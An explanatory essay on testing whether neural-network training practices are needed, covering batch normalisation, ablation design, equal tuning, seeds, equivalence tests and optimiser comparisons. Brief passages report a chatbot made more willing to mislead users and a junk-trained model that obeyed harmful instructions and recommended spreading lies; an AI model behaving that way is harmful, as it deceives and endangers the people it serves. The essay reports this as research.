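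Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in a 2023 post, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, that AI "used to be a science" because its researchers once tried to understand thinking, and that most of them now just train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. One reader objected that this was like saying aerodynamics stopped being a science once people built planes. Another reader defended the post and wrote that modern machine learning is "less like modern chemistry, and more like ancient culinary arts and medicine". This reader added that it might be more like those arts just after a society had lost its traditions, when people had only a few recent rules of thumb.

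Bad practices are easier to notice in cooking than in medicine, though. A cook tastes the dish within the hour and can drop a bad recipe without knowing any chemistry. A doctor who bled pneumonia patients saw some recover and some die, but this would also have happened without the bleeding. Traditional cooking should therefore contain few practices that ruin the food, while traditional medicine could keep a lethal practice for centuries.

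Machine learning practices differ in how easily their failures are noticed. If the learning rate is far too high, the loss shoots up and the developer notices almost at once. A data filter that makes a chatbot slightly more willing to mislead its users might go unnoticed for years, especially if all competing developers use the same filter. The comparison with early medicine is therefore most worrying for practices whose failures are slow, small or hard to see.

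The aeroplane example also supports LeCun's side less than it seems to. A third commenter on the post recalled that the Wright brothers started with published aerodynamic data, found that much of it was wrong and took their own measurements. They flew before a full theory existed, as LeCun said, but only after testing the published data.

### Batch normalisation and its explanation

The talk's central example, according to a summary by CodyWild, was batch normalisation, which by then was in nearly every deep network. Developers train a network on small batches of examples. For each feature inside the network, the method takes the values *x*₁ to *x*ₘ that the feature has across the *m* examples in the batch, finds their mean μ and variance σ², and computes

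*x̂*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

*y*ᵢ = γ*x̂*ᵢ + β

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first line gives the feature a mean of zero and a standard spread. The second gives the feature a new spread γ and a new mean β, which the network learns in training along with its other parameters.

Suppose the values in a batch are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean and variance are both 5, so batch normalization turns the 6 into (6 − 5)/√5, or about 0.45. In a batch of 6, 8, 10 and 12, the mean is 9 and the variance is still 5, so the same 6 becomes about −1.34. During training, the network's response to an image therefore depends on the other images in the batch. After training, the network uses running averages of the mean and variance, so this dependence disappears.

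The 2015 paper that introduced batch normalization attributed its success to reducing "internal covariate shift". Each layer of a network receives its inputs from the layer before, and every training step changes the earlier layers, so later layers must keep adapting to a changing distribution of inputs. Holding the mean and spread of those inputs steady should make training easier. The explanation is intuitive, and many people repeated it, but Rahimi complained that the field had accepted it without good evidence.

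A few months after the talk, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the original explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained three versions of an image network: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with it followed by random noise. The noise shifted and stretched the values that each layer passed on, and its mean and spread changed at every training step. This restored the instability that batch normalisation was supposed to remove, so if the original explanation were right, the noisy version should have lost most of its advantage over the network without batch normalisation.

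The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than the plain one, even though its layers received less stable inputs than the plain network's. When the researchers added the same noise to the plain network, it could not train at all. They also measured the shift more directly, by checking how much updating the earlier layers changed the direction in which a later layer needed to move. Batch normalisation did not reliably reduce this change and sometimes increased it.

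Their own explanation was that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters move. The slope at the current point then remains a good guide for a longer step, so developers can use higher learning rates. Other ways of rescaling the signals, which did not hold the mean and variance steady, worked about as well. This supports the new explanation over the old one, although the experiments used fairly small networks. Smoothing may not be the full explanation, however. *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a forum discussion, quotes a paper in which a deep image network was frozen at its random starting values and only γ and β were trained. The network still reached 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-category test where guessing would give 10%.

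So the accepted explanation was wrong, but the practice worked anyway. This would not have surprised Rahimi and Recht, because the text of their talk said that batch normalisation "works amazingly well in practice". Rahimi panicked on stage and left that sentence out.

Tests of the supposed mechanism behind forced password changes hurt the case for them more than similar tests hurt the case for batch normalisation, because the mechanism was nearly all the evidence anyone had for forced changes. There was other evidence for batch normalisation, since people had trained networks with and without it. Refuting an explanation of why a practice works should lower confidence in the practice only to the extent that the confidence depended on that explanation.

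Even so, batch normalisation isn't a good idea everywhere. *Batch Normalization is a Hack* (2020) describes how a developer trained an image generator against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. The developer put real and generated images in separate batches, and the discriminator's outputs became nearly the same for every image in a batch. Switching to group normalisation, which uses values from only one image at a time, fixed the problem and raised the generator's score by 5%. Batch normalisation was harmful in that set-up, though the result comes from one project. Language models generally use kinds of normalisation that don't mix examples. In 2021 Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind matched the accuracy of leading image networks without any normalisation layers, using other methods to keep training stable.

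### Which explanations are worth having

Rahimi and Recht wanted more simple experiments, but a simple experiment can produce a puzzle that exists only in the simple setting. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that this has happened with some of the field's most popular research topics. By June 2025, the papers that introduced three of these topics had about 7,300 citations together.

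One of the three is grokking, in which a network gets all its training examples right early on but does badly on new ones until much later, when its accuracy on those jumps. If grokking were common, it would count against early stopping, the practice of ending training once results on new examples stop improving, because developers would miss a better model. But Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that grokking appears mainly with small, artificial datasets, and that attempts to find the standard form in realistic training had failed. Grokking is therefore a poor reason to give up early stopping.

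Double descent has a similar problem. As researchers add parameters to a network, its error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, whereas textbooks predict that it will keep rising after the first fall. The rise generally disappears when developers use early stopping or other regularization, as they normally do.

Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying such puzzles. Work on grokking led one group to find a numerical fault in a standard function and design a more stable version. They advise preferring explanations that apply to networks in general over those built to fit a single puzzle. Two explanations can be equally accurate while only one helps people train better models. They also recommend habits from other sciences, such as registering a prediction before running the experiment.

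By that standard, the smoothness explanation of batch normalisation was useful. It concerned a component that developers used, and it implied that other methods of smoothing the loss should work as well. However, a developer who only wants to know whether to keep a component doesn't need an explanation, because they can compare runs with and without it. An explanation becomes valuable when conditions change and repeating the comparison is impractical.

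### What machine learning can do that doctors could not

A developer can copy a half-trained model, then continue training one copy with a practice and the other without it, using the same data for both. This is close to observing the same patient with and without bloodletting, which Louis could not do. It can also avoid the bias that spoiled Wunderlich's comparison, since nobody has to judge which model seems strong enough for the treatment. One pair of runs may still differ by chance, because the addendum's examples showed that the order in which a computer adds numbers can lead two runs to different solutions.

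Repeating the runs is cheap for small models and very expensive for large ones. At Olmo 3's notional price of $2.75 million, five full runs with a practice and five without would cost $27.5 million. Developers test on small models and hope the results carry over to large ones, much as drug researchers begin with mice. Sometimes the results don't carry over well, as with the new optimisers whose advantage shrank as models grew.

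Measuring the outcome of an experiment can be a bigger obstacle than its price. Louis knew exactly which of his patients had died, but developers have no equally clear way to tell how often a model misleads people or what it would do in a situation nobody has tried. Soares complained that AI companies were using "alignment", which should mean that a system pursues the goals its makers intend, to describe superficial results such as a chatbot not saying bad words. Bad words are easy to count, as extra heartbeats were, but a perfectly controlled experiment could show that a training practice reduces bad words and still leave open whether it makes the model any safer.

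## How to test whether a practice can be removed

A developer who doubts a practice can train one model with it and another without it, then compare them. Published comparisons of this kind have often gone wrong, usually because one side had better settings or because each side had only a single run. A sound test has seven steps, and the developer takes the first three before training anything.

### 1. Pick the suspects

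A training recipe has hundreds of parts, too many to test, so it makes sense to start with practices whose support was weak or has since disappeared. Some spread without any test, such as cutting the learning rate tenfold at a time, which Mishkin and colleagues found to be about two points worse than lowering it linearly.

Developers adopted other practices to work around limits that no longer exist. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) quotes a 2010 paper's claim that training a deep network directly from random starting values "does not work very well". Better starting values and network designs have since removed most of that difficulty, so any step that developers added because of it is worth retesting.

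A practice also becomes suspect when the reason given for it fails, as happened with batch normalisation. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) pointed out that the paper that gave the original explanation never said exactly how to measure the shift it described.

Practices that seem unnecessary often turn out to be useful. Chang and Lipson call it a myth that very deep networks need normalisation, because Fixup, a method that chooses the starting parameters based on the network's depth, can train them without it. But a 110-layer image network had an error of 7.24% with Fixup and 6.61% with batch normalisation, so normalisation still improved accuracy.

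### 2. Fix the outcome, the conditions and the margin

Next, the researcher writes down what to measure, under which conditions, and what difference would be too small to matter. Otherwise, they may be tempted to wait for the results and pick whichever measure supports the answer they prefer.

The test should measure an outcome as close as possible to what developers care about, because surrogate outcomes can mislead, as they did with heart drugs. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 changes to the Transformer, the attention-based network design behind nearly all current language models. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and measured average accuracy on 12 standard tests. One change replaced softmax, the function that makes attention weights sum to one, with a function that sets each weight separately. Loss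 on unseen text was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, so the change would have ranked close to the baseline on loss alone, but accuracy fell from 48% to 32%.

The result of a comparison can depend on what is held equal, such as the amount of training text or the training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately, with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts whole matrices of parameters together, on two small language models with 18 and 34 million parameters. When both optimisers had processed the same amount of text, Muon's average loss over the run was lower by 3.3% and 4.5%. But Muon's updates take longer to compute, so training ran at less than half AdamW's speed. With equal training time, AdamW was ahead by 7.0% and 3.4%.

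Akhtar and colleagues used basic code on a single processor. They warn that the ranking by time may not hold for larger models or faster code, but their result still shows that the claim "Muon is better" is incomplete without stating what the compared methods had in common.

The margin is the smallest difference that would change a decision. For a component that costs computing time, there is a rough way to calculate it. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that if the loss *L* falls with compute *C* in proportion to *C*^(−α), then for small changes

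d*C*/*C* = −(1/α) × d*L*/*L*

Estimates of α for language models go as low as 0.05. At that value, lowering the loss by 2% has about the same effect as using 40% more compute. By the same formula, a component that uses 2% of the compute has to lower the loss by about 0.1% to be worth including, so 0.1% is a reasonable margin. No such formula exists for outcomes like how often a chatbot misleads people, so researchers have to decide how much change they would accept.

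### 3. Remove one part, or add one part

A researcher can measure what a component does by removing it from the full recipe or by adding it to a bare one, and the two results can be very different. Chang and Lipson reproduce results, gathered from several papers, for a 50-layer image network with and without batch normalisation, and with and without Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images. The networks without batch normalisation used Fixup.

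| Error on ImageNet | Without Mixup | With Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Without batch normalisation | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| With batch normalisation | 23.6% | 23.3% |

Batch normalisation and Mixup each seem to provide most of what the other does. Both look very valuable when added to the bare network, where batch normalisation lowers the error by 4.0 points and Mixup lowers it by 3.6. Removing batch normalisation from the full network raises the error by only 0.7 points, and removing Mixup raises it by 0.3. Each therefore looks nearly dispensable when removed alone, but removing both raises the error by 4.3 points. The runs came from different papers and may have differed in other ways, but differences of around four points are hard to explain like that.

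Statisticians say that two components interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Here the interaction is 0.7 − 4.0, or −3.3 points. Interactions can also be positive, when two components do little separately but a lot together. Batch normalisation is partly like this, since it shows its full benefit only with a higher learning rate. Removing components one at a time would reveal such a benefit, but adding them one at a time would miss it.

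To test whether an existing recipe needs a part, researchers should remove that part from the full recipe, because the full recipe is what people use. After each removal, they should test the remaining parts again, because one of them may have seemed unnecessary only while the removed part was doing the same job. Ten parts have 1,024 possible combinations, so in practice researchers can only check the pairs that seem likely to do the same job. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single effect also takes twice as many seeds per configuration, because it combines four averages instead of two.

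Many researchers skip these tests. Lipton and Steinhardt describe authors who propose several changes at once without an ablation, when sometimes a single change produced the whole gain. Readers then assume every change is necessary and copy them all. Trosten writes in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* that reviewers often reject a simple method for "lack of novelty" even when it works as well as a complicated one. Researchers therefore have little reason to look for parts they could leave out.

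### 4. Tune both sides equally

Removing one part without changing the other settings can make that part look more valuable than it is, as the addendum to the alchemy talk implied. Without batch normalisation and with ordinary starting parameters, the 50-layer image network had an error of 31.5%, 7.9 points worse than with batch normalisation. Fixup's starting parameters reduced the error to 27.6%, so about half of the apparent benefit of batch normalisation came from comparing it with a network whose starting parameters didn't suit it.

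The best-known demonstration of unequal tuning predates the widespread use of Transformers. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design, read text one word at a time and updated an internal memory as it went. By 2017, several more elaborate designs had better reported results on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) gave the LSTM and two of these newer designs the same number of parameters and the same automatic search for good settings, which took thousands of trials. The two newer designs were the recurrent highway network and a network they call NAS, which an automated search had designed.

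The table shows perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. The published models had 24 to 28 million parameters, and the retuned ones had 24 million.

| Network | Best earlier published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
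| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three designs improved, but the LSTM improved by far the most, moving from last place to first. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. They thought it more likely that the inventors of the newer designs had already tuned their own designs well and compared them with poorly tuned LSTMs. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported similar results with a plain LSTM. On a third, larger dataset, however, the three designs were nearly equal, and an earlier result for the recurrent highway network remained the best.

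In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer in a 223-million-parameter model and deliberately kept the hyperparameters fixed. They argued that a useful change should not need special hyperparameters, and that if hyperparameters were the main problem, a few of the changes would have worked by luck. Most changes did not help. Those that did were usually small, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used.

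A possible objection is that the researchers programmed some of the changes wrongly. They wrote to the inventors of 12 of the changes, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was right. They also tried to improve one design, the Universal Transformer, by testing 25 configurations. The best one lowered its loss after the first eighth of training from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary Transformer reached 2.182 without such tuning.

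Even so, fixed settings favour the model they were chosen for, here a close relative of the ordinary Transformer. A change that failed in this experiment might have worked with its own settings, so the failures are weaker evidence than the successes. One success was SwiGLU, a different form of the non-linear step inside each layer, which lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. SwiGLU stayed in use, and five years later Zhao and colleagues treated it as part of the standard baseline.

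A removal test that keeps the original settings is biased in favour of the practice, because those settings were chosen for a recipe that included it. If the model still does just as well without the practice, there is good reason to drop it. If the model does worse, the researcher should retune the settings before concluding that the practice is needed.

Optimisers that are tuned equally well may need different settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that the best weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. The same study found that changing only the learning rate in a recipe many papers had used as their AdamW baseline made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of those papers had claimed for their new optimisers.

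A fair search gives each side the same number of trials and a wide enough range that the best value isn't at the edge. Akhtar and colleagues allowed 23 combinations of settings for each optimiser. They also calculated the expected loss from trying only a few. With one combination picked at random, Muon's average loss would be 13.7% worse than its best, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten combinations, the figures would be 0.7% and 0.1%. So an optimiser that wins after a long search may be a poor choice for a team that can try only one combination.

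### 5. Repeat the comparison with new seeds

Trosten examined ten highly cited papers published between 2016 and 2020 at a leading computer vision conference. None reported how much their results would vary or tested whether a difference could be due to chance. The survey was small and had one reader, but the papers were among the most influential in the field.

The simplest remedy is to train several pairs of models, where both models in a pair share a seed but only one uses the practice. Each pair gives one value of Δ, the score with the practice minus the score without it. Sharing a seed cancels some of the noise, though sometimes only a little. Melis and colleagues trained models repeatedly with the same seed and found that the results varied almost as much as with different seeds, because the processor did not always add numbers in the same order. They concluded that two of their models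 had to differ by about 1.0 in perplexity for the difference to be meaningful.

Many researchers wrongly conclude that a practice does nothing when the average Δ is not significantly different from zero. Suppose three pairs give an average benefit of 0.5 points, with a 90% interval from −0.2 to 1.2. The difference is not significant, but the best estimate is still that the practice helps by half a point. A small, noisy experiment will show no significant difference for almost any practice, including ones that matter a great deal.

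To show that a practice is unnecessary, the researcher has to rule out every effect large enough to matter. An equivalence test does this. Let *n* be the number of pairs, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. The 90% interval for the true effect is the average difference plus or minus

half-width = *t* × *s* / √*n*

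where *t* comes from a standard table and is larger when there are fewer pairs. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the practice is unnecessary. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because the researcher is really doing two tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One rules out a benefit as large as the margin, and the other rules out an equally large harm.

Suppose the margin is ±0.5 points and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With five pairs, *t* is 2.13, so the 90% confidence interval has a half-width of 2.13 × 0.4 / √5 = 0.38 points. With three pairs, *t* is 2.92 and the half-width is 0.67 points, so the interval is too wide to fit within the margin.

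| Pairs | Average Δ | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.43 to +0.33 | Unnecessary |
| 5 | −0.60 | −0.98 to −0.22 | Harmful |
| 5 | −0.30 | −0.68 to +0.08 | Undecided |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.72 to +0.62 | Undecided |

If the average is −0.60, the interval excludes zero, so the model does better without the practice by more than chance would explain. The harm may still be smaller than the margin, because the true effect could be as small as −0.22. With three pairs, the interval is 1.34 points wide, but the range inside the margin is only 1 point wide. At this level of noise, three pairs are therefore too few to show that a practice is unnecessary, whatever their average.

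Even five pairs may be too few. If a practice had no effect, five pairs would be enough to establish this only about half the time, because the average has to land within 0.12 of zero. Ten pairs would be enough more than nine times in ten. A developer who only wants to drop the practice safely has an easier task, because they just have to rule out a benefit larger than the margin. Harmful practices also pass this test, but the developer would want to drop those too.

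Zhao and colleagues accounted for noise more carefully than most earlier work. They trained their baseline with three seeds, found a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and counted a change as better or worse if its score differed from the baseline's average by more than two standard deviations. Of the 19 changes, six were better, six were worse and seven were in between. But with 19 tests, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless change will pass such a threshold by luck. When they corrected for this, only two improvements remained.

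Even two may be too many, because three baseline runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation and most of the changes had just one run each. With both limits taken into account, a change would have to differ from the baseline by about five standard deviations, even before correcting for the number of tests. Four of the six losses are that large, but none of the gains are. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, is the best-supported improvement because Zhao and colleagues trained it with two more seeds and all three runs beat all three baseline runs.

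These results don't show that the seven changes in between are unnecessary. With one run each, the uncertainty is about ±0.7 points, so some of them could easily help by half a point.

### 6. Repeat at several model sizes

Melis and colleagues removed a form of dropout from their best LSTMs at two sizes. Perplexity rose by 1.6, which is not far above the noise, in the model with 10 million parameters, and by 6.2 in the model with 24 million. A researcher who had tested only the smaller model might have thought this form of dropout barely worth keeping. The larger model also had four layers instead of one, so depth may explain the difference better than the number of parameters.

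Training can also fail when a change that passed the test is used in a larger model. One of the two changes that passed Zhao and colleagues' corrected test was HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalisation to a different place in each layer. At 3 billion parameters, all three of their training runs with HybridNorm, each with a different seed, broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500. They had not retuned the settings, so HybridNorm might still work at that size with different ones.

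Seven other promising changes, including Softpick, still beat the baseline at 3 billion parameters, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, although Softpick dropped from first place to sixth. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky run would have made all seven changes look better than they were. But the gaps are several times larger than the variation they had measured in the smaller model. Their small models were therefore a fair guide to which changes would help, but not to how those changes would rank.

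The dispute over optimisers shows how hard it can be to establish how an optimiser's advantage changes with model size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew, and predicted by extrapolation that Muon would be slightly worse at 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues challenged this a few months later. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model gets wider and deeper, and applied these rules to Muon and two related optimisers. With the correct rules, the optimisers' advantage over AdamW stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but with incorrect rules it shrank quickly as models grew. So a shrinking advantage may only mean that the larger models had the wrong settings.

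The earlier study tried to address this problem by using a formula to predict good settings for its largest models, because a full search would have taken too much compute. But it checked the formula against a full search at that size only for AdamW. If the formula worked less well for Muon, Muon was tuned as well as AdamW at the small sizes but less well at the largest size, which mattered most.

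Evidence from much larger models favours the new optimisers. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models at NVIDIA with up to 72 billion parameters, about 8 billion of them active for any one token. Muon and a related optimiser, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW. They also kept working well when each update used up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. These conditions differ from those in the 7-billion-parameter prediction, so the results don't test it directly, but it is now hard to argue that the advantage disappears in large models. AdamW may be superseded in large-scale pretraining, though many people would reasonably have kept it on the evidence from 2025 alone.

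The amount of training data can also change a ranking. In the same comparison of eleven optimisers, Muon was the best when models were trained on a moderate amount of text for their size, but SOAP and another optimiser overtook it with eight times as much. Early results were misleading too, because the loss curves of two optimisers could cross more than once as the learning rate came down, so runs have to finish before anyone compares them.

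### 7. Vary the amount

Developers can scale back many practices without removing them. For each update, Muon repeats an approximate calculation five times. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated it only three times, training took 22% less time and the average loss was 0.7% higher. This was a single run, but it suggests that some of the repetition may not be worth the time it takes, which a test that only switched Muon on and off could not have shown.

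Varying the amount is most useful for choices about data. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained finished chatbots further on posts from Twitter (now X), and defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered short, popular posts, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no likes, replies or shares. For the second definition, another language model labelled posts as junk if they had superficial topics or an attention-grabbing style. Its labels agreed with those of human readers 76% of the time.

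They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, on junk and comparison posts mixed in five proportions, keeping the total amount of text about the same. They then gave every resulting model the same short supervised fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on difficult school science questions answered with step-by-step reasoning, and a score for finding and combining information in long texts.

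| Share of junk | Science, popular and short junk | Long texts, popular and short junk | Science, low-quality junk | Long texts, low-quality junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |

Xing and colleagues found that 100% popular, short junk lowered the science score by 14.9 points, while 20% junk lowered it by 0.9. If they had tested only 0% and 100%, someone might have guessed that 20% junk would lower the score by a fifth of 14.9, or about 3 points. With low-quality junk, the science score hardly changed until the junk made up all of the posts. A developer deciding whether to filter out a small share of such posts would learn much more from the intermediate percentages than from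 the extremes.

The steady fall with popular, short junk also makes the result more convincing, because chance is less likely to produce scores that fall at every step than a single gap between two models. Safety changed less regularly. On a test of whether the model obeys harmful instructions, where lower scores are better, the scores were 68.0, 68.6, 89.0, 90.6 and 88.8 as the share of popular, short junk rose from 0% to 100%. Nearly all of the change came between 20% and 50%. Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026) describes a model that refused to explain how to ruin somebody's reputation before the training, but recommended spreading lies and gossip after training on junk alone.

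The last row of the table shows that training on posts can do damage even when none of them are junk. The long, unpopular posts lowered the science score from 77.2 to 72.1, so the 0% row doesn't show how a model performs without training on posts. Training on popular, short junk lowered the score by 20 points compared with the model that had seen no posts, and by 14.9 compared with the 0% row. On the safety test, where higher scores are worse, the model that had seen no posts scored 61.4, while the model trained on 0% junk under the low-quality definition scored 83.8. Most of the harm on that test therefore came from posts that the researchers had classed as good.

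It is also unclear which feature of the junk data matters. When Xing and colleagues separated popularity from length, the gap in science scores was 16.6 points for popularity alone and 10.0 for length alone. Length mattered more for long texts, which is unsurprising because a model trained on very short posts gets little practice with long ones.

Training on ordinary data did not fully undo the damage from earlier training on junk data. Xing and colleagues took a model trained entirely on short, popular junk text and fine-tuned it on 50,000 ordinary examples, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the junk. Its science score was still 17.3 points below the original model's. A test of a practice like this has to compare models trained with and without it from the same starting point, because a model can keep the effects of the practice after it stops.

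Xing and colleagues trained a finished model on only about 1.2 million more tokens and reported a single score for each proportion of junk. Their experiment is good evidence against continuing to train a chatbot on popular, short posts, but it doesn't show how much of that material developers can safely include among the trillions of tokens used for pretraining. Finding that out would require pretraining several models from scratch with different shares of junk and repeating the runs with new seeds.

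## Four practices that were dropped or revised in neural network training

Few well-known practices in neural network training went through all seven steps before developers dropped or revised them. Researchers often changed several things at once, and later work has revised some of their conclusions.

### Layer-by-layer pretraining

Before about 2006, networks with more than two or three layers were hard to train. Training works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how each layer should change. At every layer, the calculation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the activation function, the non-linear function the layer applies to its values. The sigmoid, a common activation function at the time, has a slope of at most 0.25. Over ten layers, the product of these slopes is at most 0.25¹⁰, about one millionth, so the early layers barely learned unless large weights made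 up for it.

Around 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and others got round the problem by training one layer at a time on unlabelled data. The first layer learned to turn each input into features that contained enough information to reconstruct it. The researchers then froze that layer, trained a second layer in the same way on those features, and repeated the process for each layer above. Finally, they added an output layer and trained the whole network on labelled examples. By the time a training signal had to pass through the full depth of the network, the layers already had sensible parameters.

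This method is called unsupervised pretraining, and for several years it was standard advice for deep networks. Sander Dieleman, the winner of a contest to classify galaxies, described its decline in a comment that FastML's *Deep learning these days* reprinted. According to Dieleman, pretraining had addressed the shrinking signal and poor performance on new data. Rectified linear units solved the first problem, and dropout solved the second.

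A rectified linear unit, or rectifier, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so the signal does not shrink as it passes through. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio compared rectifiers with tanh, an S-shaped function like the sigmoid. They trained networks with three hidden layers on four image datasets, with and without unsupervised pretraining. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network got wrong.

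| Dataset | Tanh, no pretraining | Tanh, pretrained | Rectifier, no pretraining | Rectifier, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.57 | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 52.62 | 50.79 | 50.86 | 49.96 |
| Distorted characters (NISTP) | 36.46 | 35.89 | 32.64 | 32.86 |
| Toy objects (NORB) | 19.29 | 17.66 | 16.40 | 16.46 |

Pretraining lowered the average error by 1.1 points for the tanh networks but by only 0.2 for the rectifier networks. On two of the datasets, the rectifier networks did very slightly better without it. Pretraining and rectifiers interacted much as batch normalisation and Mixup did.

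Pretraining is best described as superseded. It clearly helped tanh networks, but lost most of its value when researchers changed another part of the training setup. It remained useful where labels were scarce. Glorot and colleagues reported that rectifier networks could still benefit from extra unlabelled data, and Dieleman made the same exception.

That exception turned out to matter more than the rule, because there is far more unlabelled text than labelled text. By 2018 researchers were again pretraining networks on unlabelled data and then fine-tuning them on labelled examples. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a Transformer on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The larger of their two models raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, to 80.5, 7.7 points above the previous best. The gains were especially large on tasks with very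 little labelled data.

The new pretraining kept the idea of learning from unlabelled data first but changed almost everything else. It trained all the layers together, and the network learned to predict missing words instead of reconstructing its input one layer at a time. An experimenter who concluded in 2011 that unsupervised pretraining was unnecessary would have been right about the version they tested, on tasks with plenty of labels, but badly wrong about language tasks.

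### Next-sentence prediction

BERT had two pretraining tasks. In the main one, the training program picked 15% of the tokens in a text, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. The second task was next-sentence prediction. Each input contained two segments of text, and the model had to classify whether the second followed the first in the original source. Half the time it did, and otherwise it came from elsewhere in the training text.

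Devlin and colleagues added this task because many applications depend on the relation between two texts, such as a question and a passage that may answer it. Predicting missing words doesn't directly teach a model these relations. They also ran an ablation on the smaller BERT model, which has 110 million parameters.

| Test | With next-sentence prediction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 88.4 | 84.9 |
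| Does one sentence follow logically from another? (MNLI) | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 86.7 | 86.5 |
| Is this review positive? (SST-2) | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| Find the answer in a passage (SQuAD 1.1) | 88.5 | 87.9 |

The drop of 3.5 points on QNLI looked like good evidence, and it was consistent with the reason for adding the task. The other drops were between 0.1 and 0.6 points, small enough that training with a few more random seeds might have changed them.

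A year later, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated BERT's pretraining with more care. They tuned the peak learning rate and the length of the warm-up separately for each set-up, and reported the median of five seeds. They compared four ways of arranging the input:

- **Segment pairs**: BERT's original format, with next-sentence prediction.
- **Sentence pairs**: the same task, but each half is a single sentence, so inputs are much shorter.
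- **Full sentences**: continuous text of up to 512 tokens, which may run over into the next document, without next-sentence prediction.
- **Single-document sentences**: the same, except that an input stops where its document ends.

| Input format | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Exam questions (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment pairs, with the task | 90.4 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 92.9 | 64.2 |
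| Sentence pairs, with the task | 88.7 | 76.2 | 82.9 | 92.1 | 63.0 |
| Full sentences, without the task | 90.4 | 79.1 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 64.8 |
| Single-document sentences, without the task | 90.6 | 79.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 65.6 |

Models trained on continuous text without next-sentence prediction matched or beat the original setup on every test except SST-2, where they scored 0.2 to 0.4 points lower. Liu, Ott and colleagues removed the task from their recipe. Their final model, which also trained for longer on more data, set new records on four of GLUE's nine tasks.

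Both ablations may well be correct. Next-sentence prediction needs two segments, but a researcher can remove the task and keep the paired format. In half the inputs, the model then still reads two unrelated pieces of text, each much shorter than the 512-token limit. It has less context for predicting missing words, and it no longer gets any training signal from the pairing. A fair test of removing the task would use continuous text, because a developer who had never heard of the task would use that.

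The first two rows show how much format can matter. Both models trained on next-sentence prediction, and shortening the segments to single sentences lowered scores by 0.8 to 2.5 points. Removing the task lowered scores by less than that in four of the five tests in the original ablation.

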